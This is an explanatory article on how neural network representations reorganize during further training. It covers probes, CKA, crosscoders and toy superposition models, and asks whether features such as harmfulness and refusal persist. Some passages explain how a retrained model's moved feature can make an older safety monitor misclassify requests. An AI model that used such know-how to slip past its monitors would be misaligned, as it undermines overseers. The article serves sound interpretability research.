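# How neural networks reorganize their internal representations during training and fine-tuning, and whether value-relevant features persist

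## Representations, features and the question of whether values survive retraining

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers example by example, and the network comes to encode properties of its inputs, such as edges and shapes in images or grammar and topic in text. The language models behind chatbots also encode whether a statement is true and whether a request is harmful. Developers keep training these models long after they first work, and each further round can change what the network encodes, how it encodes it, and how later steps of the computation use it. A model's good conduct may depend on some of these encoded properties, so it matters whether they survive further training. A related, older philosophical question is what happens to an agent's goals when the agent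 replaces its picture of the world.

### Layers, weights and training

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design most current models use, each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes each token separately. The numbers that pass through the layers for a given input are the *activations*. The *weights* are the numbers that govern how strongly one activation feeds into the next, and they stay the same for every input until the model is trained again. A *representation* is the pattern of activations that encodes the input at a given layer.

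The largest of the six open models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) has about 379 billion weights and 61 layers. Its vectors hold 6,144 numbers each, so a single token produces about 375,000 activations, counting only the vector that each layer passes to the next. After the last layer, a final matrix of weights (the unembedding) converts the vector into a score for each of the 250,624 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The term *readout* refers generally to whatever turns a representation into an output, and in the narrow sense to the unembedding.

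Training works by small corrections. The model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real text, and a formula compares them with the token that actually came. The result is the loss *L*, which is low when the right token had a high probability. For each weight *w*, calculus then gives the gradient ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the training program moves the weight the other way:

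*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the learning rate, a small number. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, the weight falls by 0.002. The program repeats this for all the weights over trillions of tokens.

The loss in this scheme depends only on the output, so gradient training favours whatever internal encoding helps prediction and exerts no pressure to preserve an old encoding for its own sake. If one layer began to encode a property in different activations, and every later layer read it from those activations, the output could stay exactly the same.

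Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. *Pretraining* comes first and takes most of the computing power. The K2 Team's largest model, for example, learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. This produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. The team then trained it with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. They call this mid-training, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition. *Continued pretraining* is a broader term for any further training on large amounts of text, with the pretraining objective, after pretraining has ended. A developer might use it to teach a finished model about medicine or the events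 of the past year.

*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations; preference optimization, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of their model, each for a different domain, such as search or tool use. They then merged the five sets of weights into one and finished with supervised fine-tuning on roughly 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the number used in pretraining. Chat models usually learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often continue to fine-tune models after release to keep them up to date.

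To find out what a training stage did to a network, researchers need its weights from before and after. A copy of the weights saved during training is called a *checkpoint*. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints across its six models, which is unusual because most developers release only the final one or none.

### A concept as a direction

A concept such as "harmful" is usually spread across many of the 6,144 numbers in an activation vector. Researchers call a property of the input that the network encodes a *feature*, and they usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. Under this common working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, the property is present to the degree that the activation vector extends along that direction. An early sign of this came from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man"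 to "woman".

Suppose that a layer has three activations instead of thousands, and that they average (4, 5, 2) over a batch of harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) over a batch of harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing it by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives a direction of length one, *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, subtracted averages in the same way to obtain a harmfulness direction from three chat models.

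To project a new vector on *d*, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. A request for help with breaking into a neighbour's house might produce the activations (4, 4, 1), which project to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5.6. A question about how to kill the lights in a room, which Zhao and colleagues chose as an example because it is harmless but sounds harmful, might produce (2, 0, 6), which projects to 1.2. The two averages project to 6.4 and 1.4, so a cut-off halfway between them, at 3.9, sorts both requests correctly. The large third number in the second vector has no effect on the score, so it can help represent other features. A real activation vector has sizeable projections on many directions at once, and networks seem to fit in more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

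This is a working model, and some features do not fit it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the strong claim that networks represent all their features as directions from the weak claim that they represent some features this way. The strong claim looks false. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which a single direction cannot represent because a circle needs two dimensions. Interventions on the activations showed that two models use these circles to calculate with days and months. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes curved encodings of the character count that a model uses to decide where to break a line.

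Features that bear on conduct seem to have simpler, linear representations. The published examples that Lee and colleagues collected include truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy, deception and harmful behaviour. But the meaning of a direction can change even when the weights don't. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information on the "factual" side of a direction at the start of a conversation can be on the "non-factual" side by the end. Information relevant to the conversation shifted, while generic information mostly did not. Anyone comparing two checkpoints should therefore give both the same text.

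Whether researchers find a feature also depends on how they define it. Lee and colleagues retell the case of a small network trained on records of Othello games. Simple classifiers trained to detect whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when the categories were "my stone" and "your stone" instead, because the network represented the board relative to the player. For this reason, Lee and colleagues want every claim about a linear representation to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the test data. Training changes the model, so researchers who claim that a feature survived it have to keep the layer, the feature definition and the test data the same.

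### What further training can do to a feature

Suppose now that a developer takes the toy network above and trains it some more.

The harmfulness feature may be a *kept* feature, encoded in nearly the same direction before and after retraining. If the old direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the recomputed one is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the projection of one on the other is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. In a space of 6,144 dimensions, the projection of one random direction on another is typically within about 0.01 of zero, so a value of 0.96 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

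It may be a *moved* feature. The information survives in a different direction, and a linear or affine map (a matrix multiplication, with or without a constant shift) recovers it. If training reorders the three numbers from (*a*, *b*, *c*) to (*c*, *a*, *b*), the burglary request becomes (1, 4, 4), the question about the lights becomes (6, 2, 0), and the new harmfulness direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Along the new direction the scores are still 5.6 and 1.2, so the network has lost no information. Along the old direction they are 3.8 and 5.2. A monitor built before the retraining, with its cut-off at 3.9, would now pass the burglary request and flag the question about the lights.

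Whether a moved feature is "the same" feature is partly a matter of convention. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If representations that differ only by a rotation count as the same, the shuffled network is unchanged, even though it has changed completely for someone who has to maintain the monitor.

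A feature is *rebuilt* when a different encoding replaces the old one and groups inputs, or computes over them, differently. For example, a network might stop encoding harmfulness directly and instead encode how dangerous the requested knowledge is and, separately, what the person asking seems to intend. A locksmith's question and a burglar's question that used to produce similar activations would then produce very different ones. If the old activations for the two questions were identical, no linear map of the old space can reproduce that difference. Rebuilt features are easy to mistake for moved ones because the old label may still be decodable from some combination of the new features.

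The feature is *lost* if even a freshly trained probe cannot decode it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test for a property. For example, the probe would do no better than guessing when it classified requests as harmful or harmless from their activations. The Othello case is a reason not to conclude too early that a feature is lost.

In *changed use*, the feature is still represented, but later computation uses it differently. The toy network might still give the burglary request a score of 5.6 but help with the burglary, because its later layers no longer turn a high score into a refusal. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. Researchers can establish with a probe that a representation has formed, but to establish that the network uses it, they have to alter it and see whether the output changes to match. Changed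 use can occur with a kept feature or a moved one, so it has to be assessed separately from the other four outcomes.

Something close to changed use occurs in real models. *DataShield* (2026) found that after language models were fine-tuned on harmless instruction data, harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable inside them. The score for perceived harmfulness barely changed, while the score for compliance rose considerably more.

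### Ontological crises, features and values

An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent replaces the world model in which its goals are stated. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious which states satisfy the goal. Unlike this agent, a trained network has no explicit goal written by a programmer, only learned computation in which later layers respond to features from earlier ones. But if the network rebuilds its concepts as it learns, whatever depends on the old concepts may stop working as it did. For example, a disposition to refuse "harmful" requests may have nothing definite to respond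 to once the network categorizes the world differently.

The analogy is imperfect because training adjusts the later layers together with the earlier ones. When a feature's representation changes, a disposition that depends on it can adapt if the training data exercise that disposition, because the loss would rise otherwise. The worry is greatest for dispositions that the data do not exercise. For example, tax documents contain few harmful requests, so when a developer fine-tunes a model on them, little in the loss preserves the link between the model's harmfulness feature and refusal. How often that link breaks is an empirical question.

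A *value-relevant feature* is one that a model's good or bad behavior may depend on, such as harmfulness, truth or a character trait like sycophancy. A probe can find such a feature even if the rest of the network never uses it, and a feature that the network does use is not by itself a value. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the complete proposition wouldn't tell us whether the system treats it as a goal, a belief or an assumption made for the sake of argument.

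Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that a model's recognition of harm can be changed separately from its tendency to refuse. They took harmless instructions, appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and shifted the model's activations along either a harmfulness direction or a separate refusal direction. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes. Shifting them along the refusal direction left the answer at no, although the same shift tends to make the model refuse an ordinary request. A harmfulness feature that survived retraining would be useful to a model that sought out harm as well as to one that avoided it.

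## How a change in representation is measured

To compare two checkpoints, researchers run the same inputs through both and record the activations at the same layer. With *n* inputs and *p* activations per input, this gives two tables with *n* rows and *p* columns, *X* for the old checkpoint and *Y* for the new one. Researchers usually centre the tables before comparing them, by subtracting each column's average from its entries. The many ways to score how similar the tables are often disagree, because they are insensitive to different kinds of change.

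### Two scores for a rotated network

The simplest score is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activation vectors for an input:

cos(*x*, *y*) = *x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two activation vectors, *x* and *y*, after each is divided by its length, ‖*x*‖ or ‖*y*‖. The score ignores length, so a checkpoint whose activations were all exactly double those of an earlier one would still score 1 against it. But a change of coordinates between the checkpoints can greatly lower the score even when no information is lost.

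If training rotated every activation vector by 90 degrees, the network's output could stay the same, as long as the later weights rotated to match. But the dot product of each old vector with its new version would be 0, so by this measure nothing of the old representation would remain. For example, if the rotation turns each pair of activations (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), then (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), and the dot product is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0.

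Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing relations between inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. For every pair of inputs, one multiplies the two activation vectors to see how similarly the checkpoint encodes them. CKA is the cosine between the old list of these pairwise similarities and the new one. For centred tables, the linear version that most researchers use simplifies to

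CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*YᵀX*‖² / (‖*XᵀX*‖ · ‖*YᵀY*‖)

where ‖ ‖ now stands for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. A rotation *Q* changes neither lengths nor angles, so if *Y* = *XQ*, then *YYᵀ* = *XQQᵀXᵀ* = *XXᵀ*, and CKA is exactly 1. The rotated network therefore has a cosine of 0 and a CKA of 1. The cosine matters more for reusing an old monitor, and CKA for whether the network still distinguishes the same inputs.

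Uniform scaling also leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted an index with this sensitivity. They proved that an index unaffected by every invertible linear map gives all representations the same score once a layer has at least as many activations as there are inputs. They also trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starts and checked how often each index matched a layer to its counterpart in another network. CKA found the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, linear regression 45.4 percent, and the best index based on canonical correlation, an older technique, 15.1 percent. The differences between indexes were small on transformers.

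### A deleted feature that CKA misses

Now suppose that a layer encodes two features at right angles to each other. Summed over the data, the squared activations come to 100 for the first feature and 1 for the second, and the two are uncorrelated. Training deletes the second feature and leaves the first alone. Then *XᵀX* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, while *YᵀY* and *YᵀX* both have 100 and 0, and

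CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 10,000 / 10,000.5 ≈ 0.99995

If the second feature was harmfulness, the network has lost it completely and the score still rounds to 1.00.

This happens because CKA weights each matching pair of directions by the product of their variances, so the first feature counts 10,000 times as much as the second. Real networks show the same weakness. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) tested image classifiers and found that, on average, 99 percent of components had to be deleted before CKA showed a change larger than the ordinary difference between two random starts. The paper's own measure required 90.25 percent. CKA can also be too sensitive. When *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the strongest component from a synthetic representation, CKA fell from 1 to 0.273.

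This matters for value-relevant features because harmful requests are rare in ordinary text. A harmfulness feature probably contributes little variance there, even if much of the model's behavior depends on it. Including many harmful requests in the test inputs would help, though features with more variance could still dominate the result.

### The reliability of CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the activation vectors shift by a distance *c* in one direction and the rest stay put. They proved that as *c* grows, linear CKA between the original and shifted tables approaches

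*r*/(1 − *r*) · ‖*m*‖²/*s* · √*D*

where *r* is the fraction of vectors that stay put, *m* is their average, *s* is the average squared length of all the original vectors, and *D* is the effective number of dimensions. The result holds even if just one vector differs from the rest, in which case the limit is usually close to 0. One outlier among tens of thousands of inputs can thus make two otherwise identical representations look unrelated.

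They then took the activations of a classifier's last hidden layer for 10,000 images and shifted some of them without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and shifted versions dropped to about 0, although a single linear classifier still labeled both with over 90 percent accuracy. They could also train a network to produce almost any pattern of CKA scores between its layers, including pictures of a Christmas tree and a goblin, without reducing its accuracy from 85.9 percent to below 85.3. High scores can also mislead, since the early layers of a properly trained network had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained one despite having very different filters.

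Chat models are not trained to manipulate their CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter some of these problems. But outliers do occur naturally, and earlier work they cite traced a well-known pattern in the CKA scores of large networks to a few dominant data points. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the measure captures.

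Later work has only partly fixed CKA's problems. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists variants meant to be more robust, including an unbiased estimator and a version computed within classes. But removing bias does not change CKA's emphasis on strong directions. In the deletion test in *Geometric Stability*, the debiased score was 0.262, about as low as the ordinary one. Problems with sample size are easier to fix. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most variants became stable at around 10,000 images.

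A control for random variation is probably the most useful addition. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, compared medical text models after continued pretraining with two different objectives. The models' divergence, 1 − CKA, was about 56.5 percent, but two models with the same objective and data order diverged by 49.7 percent when only the random seed differed. The effect of the objective was clearest in the lowest eight layers, where the divergence was more than nine times the divergence between seeds.

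### Rotations and linear maps

Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the rotation that brings the old activations as close as possible to the new ones:

min over rotations *Q* of ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖

The remaining distance is the change that no rotation can explain, and *Q* translates an old direction into the new coordinates. The distance is 0 for the network rotated by 90 degrees. For the network with the deleted feature, the squared distance is 1, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.995, where 1 means identical. This similarity is 0.005 below 1, while CKA is only 0.00005 below 1.

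*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains the difference: CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, while the similarity that underlies Procrustes depends on the variance itself. Expressing this similarity as an angle makes small losses even easier to see, and here the angle is 5.7 degrees. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that Procrustes did consistently well in tests that included deleting important directions. But Procrustes still gives one score for the whole layer, and few people would see a similarity of 0.995 as a cause for concern.

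Procrustes also needs tables of equal width. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) reduces both systems to the same number of dimensions and treats that number as a separate analytical choice. Two checkpoints of the same model already have equal widths.

A moved feature may have undergone stretching as well as rotation. To allow for this, one can fit a general linear map *B* from the new activations to the old and compute the share of variance that it explains:

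*R*² = 1 − min over *B* of ‖*X* − *YB*‖² / ‖*X*‖²

If a layer has as many activations as there are inputs, such a map can fit almost anything, so a fair test needs more inputs than activations and must evaluate the map on held-out inputs. Strong directions dominate here too, so *R*² is 100/101, or 0.99, even with the feature deleted. A better test is whether the map predicts the score of the feature in question.

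All of these comparisons use two endpoints, and a network can travel a long way and end up near where it started. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, describes each checkpoint by the matrix *ρ* = *XᵀX* / Tr(*XᵀX*), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and measures the Bures distance between checkpoints:

*d*(*ρ*, *σ*) = √(2 − 2 Tr√(√*ρ* *σ* √*ρ*))

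The length of a representation's path through training is the sum of the distances between successive checkpoints. In small classifiers, the ratio of this length to the distance between start and finish predicted how much the representation would drift under further training, but that distance alone did not. This result may not carry over to language models. In grokking, where a network begins to generalize long after fitting its training data, researchers who read a metric too early can misjudge what the network has learned.

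### Old probes and fresh probes

A probe tests one chosen feature, so it avoids the problem of strong directions drowning out weak ones. A linear probe computes

*P*(feature present) = sigmoid(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the activation vector and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the direction *w* and the constant *b* that best fit labelled examples, by minimizing −*y* log *P* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *P*), with *y* = 1 for inputs that have the property and 0 for the others.

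To find out what happened to a feature, researchers can test the old probe, unchanged, on the new checkpoint and compare it with a fresh probe trained on the new activations. In the earlier example of a network that reordered its three activations, the old probe would get both requests wrong and the fresh one would get both right. If the old probe works, the network has probably kept the feature. If only the fresh one works, the feature has moved or the network has rebuilt it. If neither works, the feature may be lost.

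The old probe can fail even when the feature's direction hasn't changed, because a constant shift in the activations puts the cut-off in the wrong place. Refitting *b* alone checks for this. Old probes can also lose accuracy gradually as training continues. A fresh probe can succeed without detecting the feature, by picking up another property that happens to go with the label in the training examples, such as the blunt wording of many harmful requests. If it fails, the feature may still be present, since a linear probe can miss a feature that has a curved encoding or a poorly chosen definition.

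### Stitching and patching

Model stitching tests whether later layers can work with what earlier layers produce. The researcher takes the layers up to some point from one checkpoint and the remaining layers from the other, and joins them with a linear map *S*:

output = later layers of new checkpoint (*S* · early layers of old checkpoint (*x*))

One way to obtain *S* is a least-squares fit between the two sets of activations, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also considers as a similarity index. Another is to train *S* on the task and freeze everything else. If the stitched network performs about as well as the original, a linear map can turn the old representation into one the new layers can use. Leaving out *S* is a stricter test, because the new layers must then use the old activations unchanged.

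A trained *S* can learn part of the task itself, which makes the two checkpoints look more compatible than they are. Features that the later layers don't use have no effect on the result. Performance on average text also reveals little about performance in rare situations, so a stitching test for harmfulness would need to measure refusals of harmful requests.

Activation patching shows more directly whether a feature matters to the output. One replaces an activation, or its projection on one direction, with the value from another input and records the change in some measure *m* of the output:

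effect = *m*(with the patch) − *m*(without it)

For example, a researcher could replace the burglary request's harmfulness score of 5.6 with 1.2, the score of the question about the lights. If the model then stops refusing, its refusal depended on that score. If the same patch makes no difference after retraining, but a new probe still finds the feature, the model has changed how it uses the feature. If retraining has moved the feature, the researcher must patch along its new direction. Otherwise the researcher may mistake a moved feature for one that the model no longer uses.

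Patching thousands of features one by one is expensive. Attribution patching estimates each effect by multiplying the change in a feature's activation by the slope of *m*:

effect of feature *i* ≈ [*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ᵢ(*x̃*)] · ∂*m*/∂*f*ᵢ

where *x̃* is an altered version of the input *x*. This is accurate only if *m* responds roughly in a straight line. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, averaged the slope over several points between the two inputs to reduce the error. Using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", they ranked features by their estimated contribution to choosing the right verb form. They then checked the ranking by removing features outright, and a few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore performance. Even an exact patch can mislead, because it may create a combination of activations that no real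 text would produce.

### Sparse autoencoders and their random seeds

Probes and patches require a researcher to name the feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of features from the activations. It rewrites an activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α · penalty(*z*)

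The encoder *E* and the function σ produce the feature activations *z*, most of which are 0. Each column of the decoder *D* is one feature's direction, and *b* and *c* are constants. The penalty favours few active features at once, though some versions instead keep only the *k* largest activations (TopK). To compare two checkpoints, one can train an SAE on each and match features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity, often at least 0.7.

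However, two SAEs can learn different features even when they are trained on the same checkpoint. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, the two dictionaries shared only 30 percent of their features. With 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M, they shared 42 percent. Even among nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in no other, and many of these were clearly interpretable. So dictionaries from two checkpoints could share only 40 percent of their features even if the training between those checkpoints changed nothing.

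*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that SAE training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from their own result to the earlier paper's smaller dictionaries and different activation function. In their tests, SAEs with the older design also agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests the problem is less serious than it looked. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them, though most features reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word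 fragments. Removing them harmed next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Together, the unstable features spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, so the dictionaries seem to have divided the same region differently.

New dictionaries built from the features that reappeared most often across runs were more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Other groups have tried anchoring features to the data, combining several SAEs, and training on text that the model itself generated. This is progress, but a small effect on average prediction doesn't rule out a large effect on a rare dangerous request. Anyone who compares SAEs across checkpoints still needs a second SAE on the same checkpoint as a control. Without it, a gap between activation similarity and SAE similarity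 after fine-tuning is hard to interpret.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching separate dictionaries by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. In the version that Ge and colleagues used, the encoder adds up contributions from every checkpoint *t* to get one shared set of feature activations:

*f*(*x*) = σ(Σₜ *E*ₜ *a*ₜ(*x*) + *b*)

Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that checkpoint's activations:

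*â*ₜ(*x*) = *D*ₜ *f*(*x*) + *c*ₜ

Training minimizes

Σₜ ‖*a*ₜ(*x*) − *â*ₜ(*x*)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(*f*ᵢ(*x*) · ‖*d*ᵢₜ‖)

where *d*ᵢₜ is the decoder direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Ω is a function that penalizes active features.

The activation *f*ᵢ is the same for all checkpoints, so only the decoder vector *d*ᵢₜ can account for differences in the feature's strength between them. If *f*ᵢ is 5 and the norm (the length) of *d*ᵢₜ is 0 at an early checkpoint, 0.4 at a later one and 1 at the end, the feature contributes vectors of length 0, 2 and 5. Training pushes the norm towards 0 at checkpoints where the feature is absent, because a non-zero decoder there would worsen the reconstruction and increase the penalty. Where the feature is present, accurate reconstruction requires a longer vector. The norm therefore indicates the feature's strength at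 each checkpoint, and the cosine between *d*ᵢₜ at two checkpoints shows how much the feature's direction has changed. Including the norm in the penalty also prevents the crosscoder from reducing the penalty by making activations tiny and decoders huge.

To test whether decoder norm measures a feature's strength, Ge and colleagues trained new probes at each checkpoint to predict whether a crosscoder feature was active. Probe error and decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.867, so features with larger norms tended to be easier to decode. Because the labels came from the crosscoder itself, this result supports using the norm as a measure of strength but doesn't show that the crosscoder's features are the right ones.

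For a base model and its chat version, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative norm

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖*d*(chat)‖ − ‖*d*(base)‖) / max(‖*d*(chat)‖, ‖*d*(base)‖))

The relative norm difference is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, ½ for a feature equally strong in both models, and 1 for a feature found only in the chat model. Some training penalties shrink a feature's norm for one model to 0 even though that model still has the feature, so Minder and colleagues also find the multiple of the chat feature that best fits each model's activations. If the ratio of the base model's multiple to the chat model's is close to 0, the feature is probably new.

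A crosscoder is a learned dictionary, so training it with a different random seed might divide the activations differently. It also assumes that a feature fires on the same inputs at every checkpoint. If training rebuilds a feature so that it fires on different inputs, the change would probably appear as one feature fading while others grow.

### Telling the outcomes apart

No single measurement identifies all the outcomes. CKA can't identify any of them, because its score can be high when a feature has been lost, and low when the feature was kept but there are a few outliers. It is more useful for finding layers to examine closely. To distinguish moved features from rebuilt ones, the linear map has to be fitted in both directions, predicting the old probe's score from the new activations and the fresh probe's score from the old activations. If the network has begun to distinguish the locksmith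 from the burglar, the second prediction may be the only one that fails.

| Outcome | Probes | Linear map between checkpoints | Crosscoder | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Old and fresh probes work, and their directions have a cosine near 1 | Predicts the feature's score both ways, with little change of direction | Norm persists and direction stays nearly the same | Needed only to check for changed use |
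| Moved | Old probe fails or weakens; fresh probe works | Predicts the feature's score both ways | Norm persists and direction turns | Needed only to check for changed use, along the new direction |
| Rebuilt | Fresh probe works for the old label; old probe may or may not | Fails at least one way, on inputs that the two encodings group differently | One feature fades as others grow | Inputs that used to be interchangeable may now have different effects |
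| Lost | Old and fresh probes fail, including nonlinear probes and other definitions of the feature | Cannot predict the old score from the new activations | Norm falls to near 0 and no replacement appears | No feature left to patch |
| Changed use | Fresh probe works | Any result | No reliable sign | The same change in the feature has a different effect on the output than before |

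## Phase changes in feature geometry in toy models of superposition

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so tests for whether a feature moved or disappeared are always indirect. In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features and so knows all of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial features and recorded how the networks stored them. The networks used superposition to store more features than they had dimensions. Small changes in the data could also abruptly change which arrangement of feature directions was best, and in some cases the new arrangement dropped a feature completely.

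### The model

An input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*) = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and *b* is a list of constants called biases. The matrix *W* has one column per feature, and column *W*ᵢ is the direction that represents feature *i* in the hidden layer *h*. A column of length about 1 means that the network represents the feature, and a column of length 0 means that it has dropped it. Training minimizes

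*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where the importance *I*ᵢ determines how much an error on feature *i* counts. It stands in for how useful a feature would be to a real network's task. The researcher sets both the sparsity and the importances.

Without the ReLU, the network with the lowest loss gives the *m* most important features a dimension each and drops the others. Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between two terms in the loss. Representing a feature reduces the error on that feature. But if its direction overlaps with another feature's, each produces a false signal in the other's output, which they call interference. In a linear network, this interference always adds at least as much to the loss as representing an extra feature removes.

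The ReLU makes much of the interference harmless. If two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, the false trace is negative, and the ReLU turns it into 0 when only one of the two features is active. A slightly negative bias can also remove weak positive traces. The remaining interference is mostly between features that are active together, which happens less often as the features become sparser.

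Even a toy model with five features of different importance and only two dimensions changes its geometry as the features become sparser. When the features are always active, the network puts the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions (antipodal pairs, or digons). At 90 percent, it stores all five in a pentagon.

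### Two features in one dimension

We can work out the smallest case, with two features, by hand. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p* = 1 − *S*. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance *I* ≤ 1. The weights are 1, −1 or 0, and there are no biases.

If the network stores only the first feature, with *W* = [1, 0], it reproduces that feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the second. The square of a random value between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the expected loss is *Ip*/3.

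It could also store both features in opposite directions, with *W* = [1, −1]. The hidden layer then holds *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only one feature is active, the output is correct. If both are active, with values of 0.8 and 0.3 for example, the hidden number is 0.5 and the output is (0.5, 0), so each feature is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random values averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability *p*², so the expected loss is *p*²(1 + *I*)/6.

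The two losses are equal when

*p* = 2*I*/(1 + *I*)

which is 0.67 for *I* = 0.5. If the features are active more often than that, the network does better to drop the second one. If they are active less often, it does better to store both. At *p* = 0.1, dropping the second feature costs 0.0167 and storing both costs only 0.0025.

As *p* falls, the best weights jump from [1, 0] to [1, −1] at the point where the two arrangements' loss curves cross. Both losses are 0.111 there, but the loss for [1, 0] rises with *p* at a slope of 0.167 and the loss for [1, −1] at a slope of 0.333. The lowest achievable loss therefore has a kink at the crossing, which makes the change *first-order* in physics terms. The exact threshold depends on the simplifications. For example, the curves would cross at about *p* = 0.44 if a bias could fill in the dropped feature's average value and the antipodal pair still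 had no bias.

To map this case, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of the second feature's importance, which they varied from 0.1 to 10, and the probability that a feature is active, which they varied from 1 to 0.01. They discarded the network with the highest loss and averaged the others. The phase diagram has three regions. In one, the second feature is missing. In another, the two features form an antipodal pair. In the third, the second feature occupies the only dimension and the first is missing. The boundaries between regions were abrupt, as they were in a diagram calculated from the losses of the three arrangements.

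### Polygons and shares of a dimension

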